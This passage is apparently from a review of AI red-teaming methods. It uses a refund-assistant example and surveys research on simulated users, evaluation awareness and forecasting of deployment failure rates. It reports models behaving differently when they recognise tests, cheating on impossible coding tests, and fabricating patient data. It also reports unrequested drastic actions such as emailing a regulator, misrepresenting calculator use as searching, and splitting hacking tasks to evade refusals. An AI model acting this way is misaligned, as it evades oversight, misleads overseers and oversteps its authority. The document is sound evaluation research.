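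Professional testers may know little about ordinary users. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, few of whom drew on user research when deciding which harms to look for, though one company included experienced users in its testing team. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but held back from relying on those available. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on models and neglecting the applications and social settings in which people use them.

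Someone who handles complaints may be the most likely person at the shop to notice a missing category. They would know, for instance, that people often want to return gifts. The order then belongs to whoever bought the gift, and the shop's three kinds of forbidden refund don't determine what the assistant should do.

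## Whether simulated users behave like real ones

The person who handles the shop's complaints would also know how customers write when they want a refund. Some send three words at a time, forget the order number and get annoyed when the assistant asks for it. If the model that plays the headphone customer does none of this, the shop may be testing its assistant on a kind of customer who rarely contacts it.

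### Measuring realism

One way to measure realism is to show a judge a real conversation and a simulated one and ask which is real. If the tester pairs a simulated conversation with N real ones, its win rate is

win rate = (1/N) × Σ 1{the judge picks the simulated conversation over real conversation i}

A judge who has to pick the real conversation from a pair, one real and one simulated, would be right 50% of the time by guessing. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge Reddit discussions paired with discussions that Llama 3 and GPT-4o had written on the same topics. Participants mistook the model's version for the real one 39% of the time. However, these were group discussions, which differ from a customer talking to a chatbot. Models can also be used as judges, and they cost less than people. If the judge is the same model as the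 target, the test also shows whether the target can tell simulated conversations from real ones when asked.

Judging conversations in pairs can miss patterns that appear only across many of them, such as every simulated customer being polite. Other researchers therefore label the messages in a whole collection, for example by length, politeness or type of feedback, and compare how often each label occurs among real and simulated users.

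### Ordinary customers

The largest comparison in a setting close to the refund example uses τ-bench, a public test in which an assistant serves airline or shop customers under a written policy. A model normally plays the customer, but in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 models play the same customers with the same assistant.

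For each habit, the researchers compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A match of 100 means the rates are equal. The table shows four habits of GPT-4o as a customer. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
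| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Simulated customers also tended to supply all their details at once and rarely blamed the assistant for its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the assistant into an index from 0 to 100 that measures how closely simulators match real users. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

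The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers were easier for it to deal with than people were. A simulated fraudster that was similarly easy to deal with would probably accept a refusal too soon and make the refund assistant look safer than it is.

The outcome doesn't always change when a simulated user sounds unlike a customer. As a simulated user, GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style. But when Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the assistant's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 between two groups of people.

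A second comparison, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, May 2026), reached a similar conclusion about everyday chatbot use. Its framework, realsim, includes about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from travel planning to nutrition. Seven simulators attempted the same tasks as the real users. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, wrote 418, and GPT-5.2, given a persona tailored to the task, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves.

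realsim compares the whole mix of labels with a measure called total variation distance:

d = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of real and simulated labels in category k. The distance is the share of labels that would have to change category for the two collections to match. For the type of feedback users gave, the distance was 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. UserLM had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied some of the real conversations in the test.

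UserLM did much worse as a τ-bench customer, with an index of 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such specialised models struggle to follow complicated role-playing instructions. This is a serious drawback in red-teaming, where the customer has to keep to a false story and pursue a particular goal.

#### A more favourable result

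In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) asked whether simulated users lead to the same ratings of assistants as real ones do. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. GPT-4o then played the users, and a model rated the assistants. The researchers compared the simulated and human ratings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rank everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

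The correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents when the simulator knew only the user's task and background. Adding a profile of how the user wrote and behaved raised the maths correlation to 0.77. For documents, the profile also included what the user wanted, and the correlation rose to 0.70. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because a simulator can rank assistants in roughly the right order while making all of them look better than they are. Profiles seem to help when they describe real people. Dou and colleagues extracted their profiles from the real conversations the simulator was meant to resemble. In realsim, by contrast, a model invented a persona to suit each task, and the simulated users then revealed personal details even less realistically. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance on that measure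 rose from 50% to 78%.

Telling the model how real customers behave may not help either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits moved closer to human ones, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The shop would do better to build profiles from some of its own chat logs and check the simulated conversations against the rest.

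### Fraudsters and people in distress

All three studies mostly concern ordinary users. The τ-bench participants were role-playing, so none of their own money was at stake, and most were English speakers in the United States. Liu and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of WildChat, though they included 62 conversations about mental health.

The nearest comparison for simulated attackers is with professional testers. *Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) compares a simulated attacker, Neo, with human testers on a working chatbot that answers sellers' financial questions. Neo was about as effective as the testers. It spread its attacks evenly over five types, as configured, while the testers somewhat favoured certain types and mixed several kinds of attack in 28% of their attempts. The testers were not criminals, however, and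 a real fraudster may know the company's procedures better or may simply repeat whatever worked last time.

Simulated people in distress can be unrealistic in the same ways as simulated shoppers. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users with mental health problems, reports that its early simulated users wrote several well-formed paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told the simulator to match each persona's way of writing and to leave if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. After this change, many simulated users ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

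None of these studies compares a simulated fraudster with a real one. The shop may have better evidence in its own chats with customers it later caught making false claims.

### Making Petri's audits look real

Petri's auditor plays the user and usually invents the target's surroundings, so either the user or the surroundings could reveal to the target that it is being tested. Two projects from Anthropic's fellows programme each tried to improve one of these.

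*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make the simulated user's messages more realistic. The researchers gave a base model many real opening messages from WildChat as examples and let Petri's auditor use it to write messages. They ran ten audits in each of five scenarios that tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge model compared the realism of these audits with that of 25 real conversations in which the user was vulnerable or in a strange situation. The win rate of the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, where a perfect imitation would score 50%, but the win rate of whole conversations did not improve.

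The judge's written reasoning suggests why. The share of comparisons in which the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%, but it still often cited the conversation's harmful theme or how tidy the story was. In one case, it wrote that real people in a crisis rarely follow "such a neat narrative arc".

The tidy story is the easier problem to fix. The judge rarely cited one when it mistook a real conversation for the test, so tidiness does seem to be a flaw in the simulation. But it often cited harmful themes when it made this mistake. Better writing can't stop the judge from treating such themes as a sign of a test, because some real users do bring harmful subjects to a chatbot.

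In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to make the setting of coding audits more realistic. Their audits told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug and pass an impossible test without changing the test. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated didn't change significantly.

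This is some evidence that the earlier, less realistic audits measured the behaviour fairly. But each condition had only 50 audits, and the judge still picked out the simulated one about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario was implausible. In an audit where the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent this, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

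### When the target recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers can look for it in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness. They think the model's ability to pick out the test from a pair, when asked, is probably closer to an upper bound.

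Models recognise some tests very easily. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 identified the company's existing evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time. The model took real use for a test about 5.38% of the time, and took earlier real conversations that OpenAI gave it to continue for tests 5.12% of the time. Awareness of being tested can also rise from one model to the next. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voices this awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

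To see how awareness can bias a result, let a be the share of test conversations that the target recognises, f₁ its failure rate in those, and f₀ its failure rate in the rest. Then

measured failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

Suppose the refund assistant recognises 60% of the simulated customers as tests, and fails in 2% of those conversations and 12% of the others. The shop would measure a failure rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. If the assistant suspected only 5% of real customers of being tests, and nothing else differed, its failure rate with real customers would be 11.5%.

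The bias can also make the measured failure rate too high. If the assistant treated the tests it recognised as a game and failed in 20% of those conversations, the measured rate would be 16.8%, compared with 12.4% in real use.

#### Conflicting evidence

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. In a 2025 talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* cites similar evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus, which misbehaved more when researchers altered its internal activity so that it expressed less suspicion.

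Google DeepMind's results for Gemini are more mixed. In one test, Gemini has to prepare a clinic's incomplete patient records for an audit and can do so by making up the missing data. Another model read Gemini's reasoning and classified how Gemini interpreted each scenario. Gemini misbehaved less than usual when it treated the scenario as a possible trap or safety test, but more than usual when it treated it as a puzzle or role-play. In one run, it first called the scenario an ethics test, then concluded that it was a clever puzzle and manipulated the data.

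How awareness of being tested affects a model's results may therefore depend on the purpose the model attributes to the test. Google DeepMind concludes that such tests often can't provide even an upper or lower bound on misbehaviour in real use. These results are correlational, so they don't show that Gemini misbehaved because it interpreted the test as a puzzle.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to reduce the target's awareness of being tested by making the audits more realistic. Petri's auditor drafted four versions of each move. A copy of the target suggested over two rounds how to make each draft look more like real use, then chose the most convincing one.

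| Target | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behaviour in refined audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The refined audits differed in content from the ordinary ones, so the last column doesn't show on its own that awareness restrained the first three models and provoked GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had also hardly ever voiced suspicion in the ordinary audits, which left little for the refinement to reduce. Much of its earlier misbehaviour consisted of drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The refined audits never combined these circumstances, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the proper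 channels.

Sonnet 4.6 changed in the opposite direction. It refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but often complied when the refined audits placed the harm inside routine work or introduced it gradually.

Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a result for Gemini that has the same problem. Gram, an auditing system similar to Petri, measured almost no sabotage after its developers made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave. Either change might explain the drop. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity leave the test's wording unchanged, though the alteration may have side effects. The evidence that awareness restrains some Claude models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes other models behave worse.

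Refining an audit for realism can also lead the auditor away from what the tester wanted to examine. With GPT-5.5, the audits' adherence to their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the shop refined its fraudster this way, it might get a more believable customer who no longer tries very hard to commit fraud.

### Does the attacker have to be realistic?

A tester might argue that a simulated customer's strange behaviour matters little, because granting a forbidden refund is a real fault however the customer behaved. Whether that is right depends on what the shop wants to learn from the test.

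Results from simulated users apply best to real ones when a shop wants to know whether a determined attacker can break its assistant at all, provided a real attacker could give the assistant the same input. If the test uses the shop's own instructions and tools, and the simulated customer only types in the chat window, a fraudster can type the same words and may get the same refund. This is true even if the assistant identified the conversation as a test, because the fraudster's messages would look just as suspicious. But if the auditor also invented the instructions or the order records, a customer couldn't reproduce the input, and the failure might depend on the invented parts.

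Unrealistic audits can be the better choice for drawing out as much misbehaviour as possible. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their refined audits with ordinary ones that used a similar amount of computing and ran for up to 235 turns across several branches. In all three models they tested this way, the worst branch of the ordinary audit was more concerning than the refined audit, though less realistic. They recommend the longer audits for this purpose because current models rarely seem to behave better just to pass a test.

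But the reply doesn't make a clean result reliable, because the assistant may have recognised the test. The Sonnet 4.6 results also show that some failures appear mainly in believable conversations, so a tester who uses only blunt attacks will miss them.

When the shop is comparing two versions of its assistant, an unrealistic customer does little harm as long as it affects both versions equally. The correlations in *SimulatorArena* are encouraging on this point, but the comparison could be misleading if one version recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose both versions fail in 2% of the conversations they recognise as tests and in 12% of the rest, but the old version recognises 10% of tests and the new one 60%. The old version would have a measured failure rate of 11% and the new one 6%. The new version would look almost twice as safe, although both would fail equally often with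 a real fraudster they didn't take for a test.

Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking stays the same. For the shop, a few employees could play the same customers with both versions.

Tests with simulated users don't reliably measure how often a shop's assistant will go wrong in ordinary use. On τ-bench, the success rate varied by as much as 14 points depending on whether a person or a model played the customer, even though the assistant and the tasks were the same.

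## From test results to failure rates among real users

An attack success rate describes the attempts in a test, and the tester chose their number and kind. A simulated fraudster, however realistic, doesn't show the shop how many of its customers are fraudsters. To estimate how often the assistant fails in real use, the shop has to weight the failure rate for each kind of user by how often that kind turns up.

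### A weighted sum

If the shop sorts its conversations by kind of user, the overall failure rate is

F = Σ wₖ × fₖ

where wₖ is the share of conversations that come from kind k, and fₖ is the assistant's failure rate in those conversations. Suppose there are only two kinds.

| Kind of conversation | Share | Failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 99.9% | 0.05% | About 500 |
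| Determined attack | 0.1% | 40% | 400 |
| All | 100% | About 0.09% | About 900 |

A test containing only attacks would show a 40% failure rate, more than 400 times the overall rate. Ordinary customers still cause over half the failures because there are so many of them.

Even if the 40% is exactly right, the shop could still be unsure of the overall failure rate, because that also depends on how common attacks are. The overall rate would be about 0.45% if attacks made up 1% of conversations instead of 0.1%, and about 0.05% if they made up 0.01%.

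This sum counts every failure equally. Multiplying each term by the average cost of that type of failure gives the expected loss per conversation. If a mistake with an ordinary customer costs the shop $20 and a successful fraud costs $200, the shop would lose about $10,000 to mistakes and $80,000 to fraud over a million conversations.

The sum also counts conversations, and one person can have several. An attacker with a 40% chance of getting a refund in each chat has a 78% chance of getting at least one in three independent chats. If someone posts a working argument on a forum and others copy it, attacks might rise to 0.5% of conversations and succeed 80% of the time. The overall failure rate would then be about 0.45%, five times what it was, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

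Each tier can supply some of the failure rates. A fixed scan gives the rate for its own requests, which represent a kind of customer only if the shop drew them from such customers' messages. An adaptive attack comes closest to giving the rate for determined attackers, though it may make more attempts than most fraudsters would or use less information about the shop. Simulated users can cover many kinds of customer if they are realistic enough. None of the tiers gives each kind of customer's share of real users, because the tester sets the mix in all three.

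The tester also has to know which kinds of user exist, because the estimated failure rate leaves out any group the tester forgets. Red teams often have little contact with users. *Organization Matters* reports that practitioners in China gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom their work was meant to protect. One named teenagers, another named people who believe others easily, and a third named only the customers of the company's shopping platform. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found a similar neglect of particular users in interviews with 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets.

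### Estimating the shares

A company that runs a chatbot can estimate some of the shares from its logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for people in distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

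ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages showing them, so a tester with a failure rate per message needs the share of messages. The suicide row also uses a broader definition for messages than for users.

OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 9% of the responses fell short of its standards. Multiplying that 9% by the 0.05% of messages in the table would not give the failure rate among real users, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic.

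Detectors can misclassify users, just as judges can misclassify replies, and because these signs are so rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI expects its estimates to change as its methods improve.

Anthropic studies usage with Clio, a tool that protects users' privacy by giving researchers summaries of groups of similar conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used it to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude had confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.

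Anthropic's summary gives the rate of severe cases as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject. Personal subjects such as relationships had higher rates than technical ones, so a change in what people talk about could by itself raise the overall rate. These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers saw only single transcripts and usually couldn't tell what the user did next.

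Reports of misuse are less helpful for estimating shares. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams to biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so counting them wouldn't show how common misuse is. But testers can use such cases to correct their lists of attackers. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

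### Hard prompts compared with real use

OpenAI also published failure rates for both hard prompts and real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The hard prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for six of the nine categories of forbidden content.

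| Category | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The rate on hard prompts is about 1,200 times the rate in real use for violence, but about 60 times for sexual content. A developer therefore can't use a single factor to convert between the two rates. The last two rows also show that a model with a clean result on hard prompts can still fail in real use.

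### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues' main proposal, which they call deployment simulation, is to test a new model on conversations that users had with the old one. The shop could do this with last month's chats. It would pick customer messages at random, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the new assistant write the next reply. A judge would count the failures.

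Because the conversations are a random sample, they already contain ordinary customers and attackers in their real proportions. The result is therefore an estimate of F that doesn't require working out each group's share separately.

The OpenAI team tried this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and compared the predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. For forbidden content, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

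For GPT-5.4, however, a much simpler forecast did about as well as the simulation: assuming that the model would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than hard prompts do is also fairly weak. The forecasts the team registered before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly better (p = 0.13). The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the data from real use. These were significantly better, but the p-value rose to 0.047 after the team corrected an error that had made the hard-prompt estimates look worse.

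The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

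The shop would face the same difficulty in simulating its order system. OpenAI worked on this problem with about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent. A second model simulated the results of the agent's actions. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results, and read-only versions of online services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all this material, and 11.6% of the time when it had none.

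A replay can also reveal failures that nobody planned to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running an automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. The search would therefore have caught it before release, but finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that such searches work.

#### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can use WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to the models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had each of the three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The failure rates predicted from them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The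 predictions were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and it lets outsiders compare models from different companies. WildChat would be much less useful to the shop, since few of its users asked for refunds. It probably also includes few criminals, because they have little reason to agree to have their conversations published.

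### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. If the shop has a rough idea of where such failures occur, it can sample more heavily there and correct for the oversampling afterwards. It might read every chat that a classifier flags as suspicious and 1% of the others, then count each failure found in that 1% as 100. OpenAI's LASER combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for safety evaluation.

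#### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that haven't yet occurred in testing. Instead of recording whether each request caused a failure, the tester estimates the probability p that it would. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these follow a pattern as the number of requests grows. Let pₙ be the level that only one request in n exceeds. For large n,

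log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b, where ψₙ = −log(−log pₙ)

The tester finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in the test, then extends the line to a larger n. Along this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest refund request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of getting a forbidden refund, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in requests gives 2.25 and then about 1.69. The forecast is a 0.56% chance for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

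Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer.

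The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, so the shop couldn't fit the line to ordinary customers' messages and use it to predict what fraudsters will achieve. The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, whereas popular models answer billions. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual request can change the forecast considerably.

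#### Making rare replies more common

The tester still needs the failure probability of each request, and measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000 directly takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the target's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

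estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are replies from the altered model, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models would give that reply. The judge's verdict h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

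The same experiments show that trying each request only once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it replied 10,000 times to each. Some of that increase may come from the judge wrongly marking replies as harmful, since those errors also add up over repeated tries.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one paraphrase raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester could measure this chance precisely for the original question and still know little about how the model answers people who word it differently.

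Angell and colleagues then split a set of paraphrases at random and used one part to predict the worst risks in another. The predictions were accurate, but the random split guaranteed that both parts came from the same source. The method also needs the model's files, so the shop couldn't use it on an assistant it rents from a provider. The researchers tested it only on single messages to fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning.

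An ordinary adaptive attack doesn't solve the problem, because it may find failures so improbable that no user will meet them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for finding examples of a rare behaviour that the model is reasonably likely to produce. In the simplest method, the tester samples replies until some show the behaviour, then trains a copy of the model on those. None of the earlier training methods did better than this one, so finding realistic examples of very rare failures still takes a lot of computation.

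### What the logs leave out

Any failure rate estimated from logs depends on noticing the failures. A successful fraud may look just like a legitimate refund, and if the judge accepts the fraudster's story, the shop will count the conversation as good service.

Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, use of OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning misuse may well prefer a temporary chat or the API, so the remaining conversations could understate the share of attackers.

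Users who give up leave little evidence. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return window has closed, the customer may leave the chat and never come back. The log then contains a short conversation with no complaint. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that measures such as clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company's goals, which may differ from the user's.

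Users can even rate riskier conversations more highly. In feedback data from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations flagged for a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Some users regretted following Claude's advice only after they had sent a message it wrote for them.

Past logs also record how people used the old model. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, but even those can't show what people will do with an ability the old model lacked. If the shop's previous assistant could only answer questions, its logs will contain few attempts to talk it into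 a refund, but fraudsters will start trying once they learn that the new one can give refunds.

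## Combining the tiers in one test programme

The shop can test the assistant with fixed scans, adaptive attacks and simulated adversarial users before it releases the new refund tool, and use what each test finds to plan the next.

Suppose a fixed scan of 300 requests produces 12 forbidden refunds, most of them after the customer mentions a promise from a member of staff. An adaptive attack starts from those 12 requests and shows that claiming a promise works far more often if the customer also disputes the delivery date. Simulated customers then make the same argument in their own words, to test whether it works in a plausible conversation. Testers add confirmed failures to the scan as new requests. The scan runs on every version, so it should catch the fault if a later change brings it back.

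Security guidance recommends much the same loop. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October by a nonprofit that works on software security, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says that in the last phase of the July draft, testers pair each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it and add successful attacks to the automated tests that run when developers change the code. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes a similar use of PyRIT, in which new code has to pass automated attack tests.

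### From the scan to the search

A search that only follows up the scan's failures will miss whatever the scan didn't test. The shop's scan never tests the delivery notes, so neither the scan nor the search will reveal that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in one. An area where the scan found no failures may also be weaker than it looks. The assistant may have refused every refund on another customer's order only because the requests were clumsy.

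The shop can reduce this risk by reserving some searches for goals that the scan didn't suggest. Suppose an overlooked area contains a fault, and each search aimed at that area has a 30% chance of finding it. Six such searches would find the fault 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶), and two would find it 51% of the time. If every search starts from a failed request, the chance is close to zero. Reserving searches leaves fewer for the area around the known weakness, where many of the finds would be repeats.

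Someone still has to identify the overlooked areas. In the OWASP manual, testers map the attack surface before they attack, so the list of areas can come from the application's design instead of earlier results. For the refund assistant, that list would include the delivery notes.

Some weaknesses don't show up in any single conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes about 74 hours of attacks by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. In ten sessions, the testers split a hacking task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of the sessions led to a working exploit, always with help from a weaker model. Fable 5.1 blocked requests that stated the objective. Similarly, a customer could ask in one chat to have a delivery date corrected, and in another for the refund that the new date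 allows. The shop's three tests would all miss this if they reset the order records before each conversation, so a person who can try requests across several chats should do part of the undirected search.

### From the search to simulated users

A search may find a successful attack message that few customers would write. Simulated users help the shop judge which attacks are likely to matter in ordinary use, but they shouldn't determine which attacks count as real, since a fraudster can send the same message even if none of 100 simulated customers sends it.

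A round without failures might mean only that the simulated customers gave up too soon or that the assistant recognised the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

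The shop also needs a comparison, because a determined customer may sometimes get a forbidden refund without the new argument. It could run 100 conversations in which the customer mentions the promise and the disputed date, and 100 in which the same customer mentions neither. If 18 of the first 100 and 3 of the second 100 end in a forbidden refund, the argument very probably makes such refunds more likely.

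### From confirmed failures to new fixed tests

Saving successful attacks as fixed tests can make the next version look better even if nobody has fixed anything. Say a search finds 50 requests that each work 30% of the time, and the testers save them because each one worked once. If they send the requests to the same assistant again, about 15 will work. Testers who ran them only on the new version could mistake this drop in the success rate, from 100% to 30%, for an improvement. They should run the saved requests several times on the old version and use that result as the baseline.

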